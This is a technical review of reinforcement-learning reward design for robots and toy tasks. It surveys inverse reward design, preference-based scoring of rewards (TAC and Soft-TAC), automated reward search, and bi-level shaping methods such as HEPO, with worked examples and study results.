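Designing a reward for a toy problem in an hour is harder in some ways than designing one in a robotics laboratory, and easier in others. A professional has weeks, can watch many more training runs, and has colleagues who may spot a mistake. But the professional's reward has many more than four numbers, no one can calculate the best policy exactly, and a single training run may take hours. Booth and colleagues list their use of a single domain as a limitation, and the 53% failure rate should not be assumed to apply to manipulation.

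The state-ranking error could easily carry over to manipulation, because many manipulation rewards, including ManiSkill's for the cube task, rank states. Policies can still learn from such rewards.

Ranking states without adding up the rewards works badly in Hungry Thirsty because the best state does not last. The agent becomes thirsty again and has to go back through the worst state to recover. A cube resting at the marker can stay there, so if the episode continues after success, rewards based on a ranking of states can produce the right behavior even if the designer never considered their sum.

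That protection disappears if success ends the episode or if the manipulation task resembles the grid. An arm sorting ten objects into a bin, for example, must leave the high-reward state of holding an object over the bin and go back with an empty gripper for the next one. A designer who ranks "holding an object near the bin" high and "far from any object" low has written something like P25's reward, and the arm may get the most reward by keeping hold of the object it already has.

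## Tests of tools that help a person write the reward

A designer often discovers a mistake in a reward only when the trained robot does something wrong. Researchers have built several tools that might expose the mistake sooner or limit the damage, though a person still supplies the knowledge of the task.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot. She expects the robot to encounter dirt paths and grass, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the paper uses as a deliberately dramatic example of anything she did not foresee. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so the robot drives through it.

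Their remedy, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, not as the full statement of it. The evidence comes from the training environments, which are the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a set of weights *w* is what she really wants:

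$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

Alice wrote the weights *w̃* for the training environment *M̃*. The list *φ̃* describes what the robot does there under her reward, for example how many squares of each terrain it crosses, so *w*ᵀ*φ̃* is the value of that behaviour if *w* are the true weights. β sets how good a designer the method assumes she is. *Z̃*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, and *P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before taking her reward into account.

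Suppose the robot can reach the target in training over six squares of dirt or four of grass. Alice writes −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. For simplicity, let β be 1 and suppose she can write only two rewards, one that makes the robot take the dirt route and one that makes it take the grass route. If grass is really worth −3, the probability that she writes the reward for the dirt route is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 0.998. If grass is really worth −1, the probability is 0.12.

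The robot then enters a new environment, where it can take a shortcut over two squares of dirt and two of lava, or a longer route over eight squares of dirt. The table compares four candidates for the true reward that were equally likely at the start.

| Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability after seeing Alice's reward | Shortcut | Going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 32% | −2 | −8 |
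| −1 | −3 | −50 | 32% | −102 | −8 |
| −1 | −3 | +50 | 32% | 98 | −8 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 4% | −2 | −8 |

Alice's reward gives strong evidence about grass but none about lava, because no training route crossed lava. Averaging over the candidate rewards doesn't help, since the good and bad values for lava cancel and the shortcut still comes out at −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. If the robot compares worst cases, the shortcut is worth −102, so the robot goes round the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists worst-case planning and comparison with a known baseline as options.

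In simulated grid worlds, this combination did substantially better than following the written reward literally. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training later disagreed. The written reward relied on one of them, but the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

The method can also be needlessly cautious, since the same calculation would make the robot detour around a harmless paved path. It also relies on the written reward working in training. If a designer ranks states without considering how the rewards add up over time, and the agent drinks forever as a result, the method will treat the drinking as evidence of what the designer wants.

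Asking the designer questions can settle some of what inverse reward design leaves open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice tunes its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program can infer from her reward only that the nonstop flight was best. It therefore offers her two rewards that both ignore stops, one that would choose a $6 overnight flight and one that would choose an $8 daytime flight. Her choice shows how she weighs price against sleep, even though she would not want either flight. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design did. Mindermann and colleagues did not test whether real people can answer such questions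 reliably.

### One reward for each situation

Designers also struggle because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and ignore the others. The method then treats every one of these rewards as evidence about a common reward:

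$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \;\propto\; P(w)\,L_1(w)\,L_2(w)\cdots L_N(w)$$

Here *Lᵢ*(*w*) is the probability that the designer would write reward *w̃ᵢ* for environment *M̃ᵢ* if *w* were the true reward. The separate rewards need not agree. A room without a vase gives no evidence about the weight for vases, so any vase weight the designer wrote for that room does no harm. The robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

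Ratner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Jaco arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Sixty participants recruited online used sliders to set four weights, for the distances from the arm's hand to the person's head and torso, the vase and the table. Each participant designed rewards separately for each environment and jointly for all of them, in varying order. A motion planner computed the arm's path directly from the weights, so participants could see the effect of a change without training a policy. An earlier study with 30 people made the same comparison in a grid world with five environments.

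On average across the two studies, people took 51.4% less time with separate rewards and rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret, the true reward lost by following the person's design. The statistical inference alone could have produced some of the improvement, so the researchers also applied it to the jointly written rewards. Separate design still led to significantly less regret in both studies.

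The arm study had twice as many participants as Booth and colleagues' study of reward design. But they were online workers, not robot engineers, and unlike real designers, they did not have to decide what the arm should do. The researchers showed them the desired path, computed from a hidden reward, and asked them to reproduce it, so that everyone had the same goal and regret was measurable.

In further grid-world experiments, dividing the work helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The two processes performed about equally when every environment contained all five, because people had to balance everything at once anyway. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Environments in which few rewards produced the desired path led to lower regret, because a reward that works there is more likely to be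 close to the true one.

### Finding the situations where a reward fails

Dividing the work helps only with environments that the designer already has. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes the next environment to look at. The program keeps 500 candidate rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. For each of 64 possible environments, it estimates how much the designer's next reward would narrow down the candidates, and it proposes the one with the highest estimate. Such an environment is informative because the candidates lead to different behaviour there, which often means that the current reward fails.

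He and Dragan tested it on a simplified driving task in which a car must merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. The designer sets six weights. He and Dragan compared the environments the program proposed with random ones and with the most crowded ones, where cars and obstacles start closest to the designer's car. With simulated designers, the program's proposals led to better rewards than either alternative.

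They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no hidden true reward this time, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. The program's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. Crowded roads were less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with the difficulties of heavy traffic. The program sometimes found failures on nearly empty roads. Several of the failures that experts rated worst were near misses that broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations alone would have missed them.

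This kind of tool could expose a reward like P23's in the Hungry Thirsty study, which failed only when food and water were far apart. But applying it to a learned manipulation policy would take a lot of computation. One proposal requires solving about 32,000 planning problems (500 rewards in 64 environments), which took four minutes with a fast planner. With reinforcement learning, each problem could become a training run. He and Dragan call the direct approach intractable and leave one that needs less computation to future work.

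### Scoring a reward against an expert's preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training once there are recorded episodes to compare. An expert looks at pairs of episodes and decides which of each pair is better. The designer calculates the return of the same episodes under a proposed reward and discount factor. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the two orderings with a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

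$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward order the same way, and *Q* is the number of pairs they order oppositely. *X*₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and *Y*₀ is the number that only the expert ties. The score can range from −1 to 1.

For example, the hovering arm from the formal analysis receives 0.1 for every step near the cube and 10 for placing it, in episodes of 200 steps. In the first of four episodes, the arm places the cube at step 50. In the second it places the cube at step 100, in the third it hovers until time runs out, and in the fourth it never reaches the cube. It reaches the cube at step 20 in each of the first three. An expert compares five pairs of these episodes.

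| Expert's choice | Rejected episode | Returns, γ = 1 | Returns, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places at step 50 | Never reaches | 13 and 0 | 8.2 and 0 |
| Places at step 100 | Never reaches | 18 and 0 | 8.2 and 0 |
| Hovers | Never reaches | 18 and 0 | 6.8 and 0 |
| Places at step 50 | Hovers | 13 and 18 | 8.2 and 6.8 |
| Places at step 100 | Hovers | 18 and 18 | 8.2 and 6.8 |

Without discounting, the reward agrees with the expert on three pairs, disagrees on one and ties on one. The score is (3 − 1)/√(5 × 4), or 0.45. With γ = 0.99, the reward agrees on all five pairs and scores 1. However, placing the cube early and placing it late give exactly equal returns at γ = 0.99, so the arm has no incentive to hurry. The score does not reflect this weakness because the expert did not compare those two outcomes.

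Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged in tasks without a time limit if the compared episodes start from the same distribution of states. They recommend using varied episodes. In the Hungry Thirsty grid, they found that scores from 12 episodes correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

The score weights every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. In the paper's driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank the two the other way, but the reward still scores 0.67 because it orders the other five pairs correctly.

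### Choosing between two rewards

To test whether the score helps people, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The rewards were either written by participants in Booth and colleagues' study or rescaled versions of those. The practitioners had to pick the reward in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. Each practitioner worked under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the rewards and their scores, and with the rewards, their scores and a plot of the rankings.

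Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the scores, and 95% with the plot. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with the rewards alone, 1.96 with the scores, and 1.83 with the plot. They also took about half as long with the scores, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the comparison left out the time an expert would need to rank the episodes.

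The researchers generated the ranking from the task metric rather than asking a real expert, and they used the same metric to decide which reward was better. The score therefore revealed much of the correct answer. The result shows that practitioners can use an accurate score and often choose badly without one, but a score based on a real expert's ranking may be less accurate. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score could mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the expert believes.

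### Writing a reward for a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, moved to a harder test in which people set the reward weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a simple simulated game where a craft must touch down between two flags. The reward has eight terms, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely.

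One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants saw. Of the 11 practitioners who took part, 5 worked without the score and 6 with it. Both groups saw the returns that their current weights gave to each clip, so those without the score could still have counted how often the returns agreed with the expert. The researchers trained agents on each person's final reward and measured how often the agents landed with at least one leg on the pad.

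Average landing success was 0.20 without the score and 0.63 with it, and reported workload was about 30% lower with it. The score saved little tuning, with an average of 44 weight changes with it and 50 without. The individual results show that these averages depend heavily on a few people.

| Saw the score while working? | Score of final reward | Landing success | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
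| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The average of 0.20 comes from one person who succeeded almost completely and four who failed completely. The difference between the groups is significant at *p* = 0.042 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 0.08. The score may well help, but one more success in the group without it would have considerably weakened the evidence.

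A high score also did not guarantee a good policy. A reward that scored 0.68 led to no successful landings, while one that scored 0.62 led to success every time. The score measures how a reward ranks finished episodes, and an agent may still be unable to learn from a reward that ranks them well. The participant whose reward scored 0.73 but had only 17% success had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing, which made the reward sparse. That term may also have rewarded safe landings away from the pad. The expert's preferences could also have contributed to the mismatch. When both craft in a pair crashed, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover before an inevitable crash. Agreeing with that judgement raises a reward's score but does not necessarily help an agent land.

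### Learning the weights from the same preferences

Since people still needed dozens of changes, the 2026 paper also describes a way to learn the weights automatically. The original score counts agreements, so a small change in a weight usually leaves it the same and gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth function:

$$\tilde\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_k^{(1)})-G(\tau_k^{(2)})]\big)$$

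Here *y*ₖ is 1 if the expert prefers the first episode of pair *k* and −1 if they prefer the second, *G* is an episode's return under the learned reward, and α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference. Training adjusts the weights to minimise 1 − *σ̃*.

The usual alternative, cross-entropy loss, keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. If the returns differ by 3 in the wrong direction, the cross-entropy loss for that pair is about 3, and if they differ by 10, it is about 10. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss is 1.995 at a difference of 3 and cannot exceed 2. One mislabelled pair therefore moves the weights less far from values that fit the other pairs.

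Muslimani and colleagues prove that random labelling errors do not change the best solution in the limit of very large α, provided that some available reward fits all the correct labels and each pair has a less than 50% chance of being mislabelled. An expert who consistently misjudges one kind of episode would break the last condition, so the guarantee does not cover such systematic bias.

On the lander, Soft-TAC rewards led to 70% success and cross-entropy rewards to 50%, but the difference was not significant. Soft-TAC did significantly better than the people who had worked without the score and about as well as those who had used it. The game's own hand-written reward led to 100% success. The gap was larger in Reacher, where a simple simulated arm moves its tip to a target. Policies trained on Soft-TAC rewards had an average return of −23.3, compared with −3.5 for those trained on the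 task's own reward, though the comparison favours the latter because the return was calculated with that same reward. In these experiments, a neural network learned the reward from people's ratings of videos, without hand-chosen terms.

Soft-TAC improved on a hand-set reward in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Using preferences generated from lap times, it raised the weight on progress from the default of 1 to 7, and the average fastest lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. The researchers kept the rest of a well-developed reward fixed, so Soft-TAC had only that weight to learn.

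### Choosing the terms as well as the weights

Except in the neural-network experiments, these tests gave the designer or the algorithm reward terms that someone else had prepared. Changing the weights on those terms may not make up for a missing one. In Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking task, for example, no change to the weights for reaching and grasping would have rewarded a grip suitable for stacking.

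Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a process that also covers the choice of terms. The designer begins by listing the task's objectives and asking why each matters, until only fundamental ones remain. Avoiding traffic, for example, matters because it saves time. The designer then chooses a measure for each objective, such as trip time in seconds.

This usually produces too many candidates, and some measure the same thing twice. The designer therefore draws a graph of which measurements cause which, and an algorithm chooses the least demanding set that covers all the important ones. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose an arm puts glasses on a shelf, and the graph lists drop height and grip force as the only causes of damage. Including those two lets the designer leave out damage, which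 may be hard to measure. But if the designer forgot that the arm can also knock a glass against the shelf, the algorithm will treat damage as covered when it is not.

An expert's answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes determine the weights. The expert might have to choose between breaking one glass and taking 60 seconds longer. If the expert prefers the delay, a broken glass must count for at least 60 times as much as a second. If the expert would not accept a delay of 600 seconds, the glass counts for at most 600 times as much. The next question uses a delay between those limits. With *n* terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to *n* log κ, where κ increases with *n* and with the precision the designer wants. The expert compares whole outcomes, so nobody has to guess what a grasp is worth at each step or train a policy before asking the questions.

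Shi and Knox report no experiments, with people or simulated designers. Their guarantees assume that the designer knows the causal links and that a weighted sum of the terms can express what the expert wants. The resulting reward function may also be too sparse to learn from. In that case they suggest adding shaping terms, and the designer again has to judge whether those are safe.

They count it as an advantage that the expert's answers can never contradict one another, since every question divides the remaining possible weights and either answer leaves some of them. This also makes mistakes hard to detect, because if the expert misreads one question, the answer can permanently exclude the right weights while every later answer remains consistent with it.

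## Algorithms that adjust or search for shaping rewards

An expert can judge how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid breaking a glass, but probably can't tell which reward values will train an arm fastest. An algorithm can search for those values by training policies on different rewards and measuring each policy with the task metric. Researchers have tried this since at least 2009, first by searching over whole reward functions and later by adjusting the reward weights during training.

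### Rewards for a learner with limits

The agents in Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid had only 75,000 steps, and a reward that differed from the task metric helped them use those steps better. With unlimited experience, they would eventually have found the best policy for any reward they were given, so rewarding the metric itself would have been ideal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own.

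A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that the difference can be large. They put two closed boxes in corners of the grid, each with food inside. An opened box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time.

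The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. Agents trained on it practised opening boxes during the first half, when there was no food, and ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating didn't start learning to open boxes until then.

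### Searching with whole training runs

Trying every reward on a list works only when the reward has few numbers to set. The charger-plugging reward has fourteen, and five possible values for each would give about six billion combinations.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, therefore used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, here reward functions, and builds each new generation from those that scored well. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on the food-and-water grid. The evolved reward led to higher fitness than the best of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 rewards, partly because the search could use any number rather than only those on a fixed list. Adding up to four irrelevant random variables to the reward's inputs slowed the search only a little.

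Robot researchers later applied the same idea to reward weights. AutoRL starts with a reward whose terms a person has chosen. It trains a batch of agents with random weights, scores each trained policy by the task metric, and uses a statistical model of those scores to pick the weights for the next run. The version in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) searched for reward weights first, then neural network sizes, because searching for both together would have taken too many runs.

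In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) tested AutoRL on four tasks using three simulated bodies. A four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker had one task each, and a humanoid had two, walking and standing up. None of the tasks involved manipulation. For each task, the search set three or four reward weights, for achievement (speed or height), effort, impacts and staying alive. It trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. With the SAC algorithm, each agent trained for 2 million steps, so a full search took 2 billion steps. With PPO, a full search on the humanoid tasks took about 158 billion steps.

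For comparison, Faust and colleagues spent the same number of runs tuning the learning algorithm's settings while keeping the standard reward. Tuning the reward gave better results on all four tasks with SAC, but only on the walker and the walking humanoid with PPO. The walking humanoid trained with SAC gained the most, travelling almost six times as far (a 489% improvement). Gains on simpler tasks were fairly small. Both kinds of tuning beat the hand-tuned defaults.

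The weights also depended on the algorithm. For the walking humanoid, the best reward with SAC weighted speed 2.7 times as heavily as impacts, while the best reward with PPO weighted speed only about a quarter as heavily as impacts. This does not prove that either reward was overfit to its algorithm, because many different weights may work about equally well. But the search scored each reward with only one algorithm, so nothing in the procedure would have prevented such overfitting.

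### Adjusting a shaping reward during training

AutoRL needs a complete training run to test one set of weights. Sorg and colleagues had already proposed changing the reward while the agent learns, using gradient ascent, which means taking small steps in whichever direction improves the designer's objective. Hu and colleagues, whose remark about cognitive bias appeared earlier, applied a similar idea to a shaping reward that someone has already written. Their modified reward is

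$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

The task reward, called the true reward, is *r*, and the given shaping reward is *f*. A small neural network with parameters φ computes the weight *z* on *f*, which can differ for every state and action. All weights start near 1, so the learner at first uses the shaping reward almost unchanged. A weight of 0 removes the shaping reward, and a negative weight turns a bonus into a penalty.

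This creates two nested problems, which is why the method is called bi-level. The inner problem is to find the policy that maximises the modified return. The outer problem is to find the weights for which that policy collects the most true reward:

$$\max_\phi \; J(\pi_{\theta(\phi)}) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\tilde J(\pi_\theta)$$

Here *J* is the expected true return, *J̃* the expected modified return, and θ the policy's parameters. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of definition is incomplete when two policies tie for the highest modified return. If one places the cube and the other hovers, the same weights give two values of *J*, so the definition needs a rule for choosing between the policies.

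Solving the inner problem completely after every change of weights would be as slow as AutoRL, so Hu and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. Run the current policy and calculate the modified rewards.
2. Update the policy to increase the modified return.
3. Run the updated policy and record the true rewards.
4. Change the weights in the direction that should increase the true return.

The last step uses the outer gradient, which Hu and colleagues derive as

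$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\theta(s,a)\;Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

*Q* is the expected true return after the learner takes action *a* in state *s*. The other factor describes how a small change in the weights would alter the probability of that action. The formula therefore favours changes that make actions with a high true return more likely. The weights affect the policy only through training, so nobody can calculate the second factor directly. Hu and colleagues offer three ways to approximate it.

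**Explicit mapping** gives the policy the weights as an additional input. The chain rule then provides the missing factor:

$$\nabla_\phi \log\pi_\theta \approx \nabla_z \log \pi_\theta(s,a,z)\,\nabla_\phi z_\phi(s)$$

This is cheap, but it measures how the policy reacts to seeing different weights, not how training with them would change it.

**Meta-gradient learning** works through the most recent policy update. That update adds α Σ *gᵢQ̃ᵢ* to the policy's parameters, where α is the learning rate, *gᵢ* is the direction that makes sampled action *i* more likely, and *Q̃ᵢ* is the modified return that followed it. Since the weights appear inside *Q̃ᵢ*, one can calculate how they influenced the new parameters θ′:

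$$\nabla_\phi\theta' \approx \alpha\sum_i g_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t f_{it}\,\nabla_\phi z_{it}\Big)$$

Here *f*ᵢₜ and *z*ᵢₜ are the shaping reward and its weight *t* steps after sampled action *i*.

**Incremental meta-gradient learning** also counts the influence of earlier weights, which shaped the parameters that the update started from:

$$\nabla_\phi\theta' = \Big(I+\alpha\sum_i \tilde Q_i\nabla_\theta g_i^{\top}\Big)\nabla_\phi\theta + \alpha\sum_i g_i^{\top}\nabla_\phi\tilde Q_i$$

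The term in brackets contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Hu and colleagues used a smaller policy network for the simulated humanoid and left out the second derivatives.

Meta-gradient learning can correct a bad shaping reward by changing its weight. Suppose closing the gripper around the cube leads to more true reward than the alternatives, but the designer has mistakenly given it a shaping reward of −0.1. Raising the weight would increase the penalty and make the action less likely, which would reduce the true return, so the outer step lowers the weight. If the weight reaches −1, the arm receives a bonus of 0.1 for closing the gripper.

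### Tests with good and bad shaping rewards

Hu and colleagues ran most of their tests on cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the attempt fails and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction that rights the pole, a harmful one gave −0.1 for reducing the pole's lean, and a third gave random values between −1 and 1. The agent chose how hard to push in one version of the task and had only two possible pushes in the other. The table shows how many steps the pole stayed up, averaged over 20 runs.

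| Shaping reward | Pushes available | PPO with no shaping | PPO with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Two | 170 | Almost 200 |
| Harmful | Any strength | About 180 | 130 with explicit mapping, about 180 with the other two |
| Harmful | Two | 170 | Above 170 with both meta-gradient versions |
| Random | Any strength | About 180 | About 170 at best |
| Random | Two | 170 | 150 |

With the harmful reward, the learned weights became negative, as in the gripper example. Agents that added this reward at full strength performed poorly throughout training. When Hu and colleagues started new agents with the weights already learned, those agents learned faster and ended up performing better than agents without shaping. With the random reward, the method limited the damage but did no better than ignoring the reward would have.

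Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which replaced the network of weights with a single weight for the whole task. When the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the single weight led to better and faster learning than any of their three methods. It fell behind only when they made the reward helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left. Adjusting a single weight is therefore probably the best first step for a designer who suspects that a term has the wrong sign or size.

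The comparison also has a problem, because Hu and colleagues set the learning rate for the weights knowing which rewards were bad. They used 0.00001 for the helpful reward and a rate 50 times higher for the harmful and random ones, so that those weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who needs the method doesn't know which rewards are bad, and the paper does not show how well one setting would have handled all the cases.

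They also ran tests on five simulated bodies: a swimmer, a hopper, a humanoid, a walker and a half-cheetah. The shaping reward favoured low joint torque. On the hopper, the two meta-gradient versions did far better than the alternatives. Both reduced torque at first, then increased it again once low torque proved unhelpful. The researchers still had to set the scale of the shaping reward by hand for each body, from 10 for the walker to 100 for the half-cheetah.

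Hu and colleagues had planted the flaws themselves, and none of the tasks involved handling an object.

### Later methods: a teacher and a contest

*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reinforcement learner, the teacher, to set the weights of hand-written auxiliary rewards. The best weights can change as the robot learns. A penalty for collisions, for example, may help at first but later make the robot keep too far from obstacles. The teacher receives a record of recent weights and results, chooses new weights between 0 and 1, and is rewarded when the robot does better at its main task.

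In simulated driving through narrow spaces, the teacher's weights led to 82.7% success and an expert's fixed weights to 80.3%, nearly a tie. On rough terrain, the teacher's weights led to 76.7% and the expert's to 34.4%. Changing the weights at random led to only 12.2%, so variety alone does not explain the gain. On a physical vehicle, the policy trained with the teacher succeeded in 5 of 5 trials and the expert's in 2 of 5. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large in the teacher's favour would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Because the weights cannot go below 0, the teacher can switch off a term with the wrong sign but cannot reverse it. Wang and colleagues did not test manipulation either.

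*SUN* (2026), a system for training robot policies, uses a language model for a similar purpose. The model can change only the weights of fixed reward terms, one stage of a task at a time.

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of complete shaping rewards and divides training time among them. Each candidate reward has its own policy. In every round, the program trains one policy a little further, scores it by the task metric, and updates its estimate of how promising that candidate is. Weak candidates soon stop receiving training time, whereas the usual procedure trains a policy to the end for every candidate.

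Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, including two in which a robot hand manipulates an object and the task reward is sparse. Averaged over the tasks, its policies performed 56% better than those from methods that train with every candidate reward for the same length of time, given the same total amount of simulation. They were about as good as policies trained on experts' rewards, and ORSO used up to eight times less computation. However, ORSO cannot improve a candidate, so at least one has to be good from the start. Its main guarantee also assumes that the best candidate leads throughout training. This excludes the case they use to motivate the method, in which an early leader stalls and a slower reward overtakes it.

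### Twelve students write rewards for a cabinet-opening arm

The best evidence on manipulation comes from Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. One follows only the hand-written reward, which they call the heuristic. The other tries to increase both the task return *J* and the heuristic return *H*, but must do at least as well at the task as the first:

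$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H)$$

To enforce this condition, HEPO gives the second policy a reward of (1 + α)*r* + *h* at each step, where *r* is the task reward and *h* is the heuristic reward. The number α rises while the second policy does worse at the task than the first, and falls while it does better. So if an arm learns to collect heuristic reward at the expense of success, the task reward gets more weight. Each policy gathers half the experience, and both learn from all of it.

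Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested HEPO on 9 tasks from the simulator Isaac Gym and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, using the benchmarks' carefully tuned rewards as the heuristic. For manipulation, the task reward was sparse. A HEPO run had a 62% chance of outperforming a run that used only the heuristic, a modest but statistically significant advantage. Training on a weighted sum of the task reward and the heuristic did slightly worse than training on the heuristic alone. The researchers suspect that no single weight suits all 29 tasks.

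Potential-based shaping did no better than the sparse reward in this comparison. The theorem's guarantee does not cover learning, though Lee, Hong and Agrawal take this result as a sign that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. They used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. A reward for one step can be a poor estimate of a state's value, so a better potential might have helped more.

They then asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of robotics and machine learning, to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students worked briefly by trial and error, some with HEPO and the others with ordinary PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained new policies on every final reward with both algorithms. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is the performance of a random policy and 1 is that of a policy trained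 on the benchmark's own reward.

| Training method | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the student's reward alone | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.03 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. HEPO did significantly better than PPO on 9 of the 12 rewards. The mistakes in these rewards came from people trying to get the reward right on a manipulation task, whereas Hu and colleagues planted theirs. The study shows that HEPO tolerates worse rewards, but not how much labour it saves, because it compared the finished policies and not how long the students worked.

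Two students gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The reversed sign in Hu and colleagues' harmful reward is therefore more realistic than it looks. Three rewards that did poorly with PPO resembled the benchmark's reward but had different weights. In one, the penalty for large actions had a weight of 1, compared with 7.5 in the benchmark. These faults look like individual slips and poor scaling. Lee, Hong and Agrawal did not examine whether the students erred in a common direction, which would be needed to show designer bias.

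### No correction without some success

All these methods use the task reward to evaluate the shaping reward, so they stop working if the learner never earns any task reward. Suppose the task reward is 1 for placing a cube, and no arm has placed it yet. Every *Q* in Hu and colleagues' outer gradient is then 0, so the gradient is 0 and the weights do not change. In HEPO, both policies have a task return of 0, so α stays the same and the arm follows the heuristic. A teacher receives the same reward for all its choices, and a search cannot rank its candidates.

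This problem does not show up in cart-pole. Every early attempt ends in a fall, but a fall at step 20 reduces the discounted return by 0.98 and one at step 150 by 0.86, so the return distinguishes better failures from worse ones from the start. The walking and swimming tasks also provide true reward throughout an episode.

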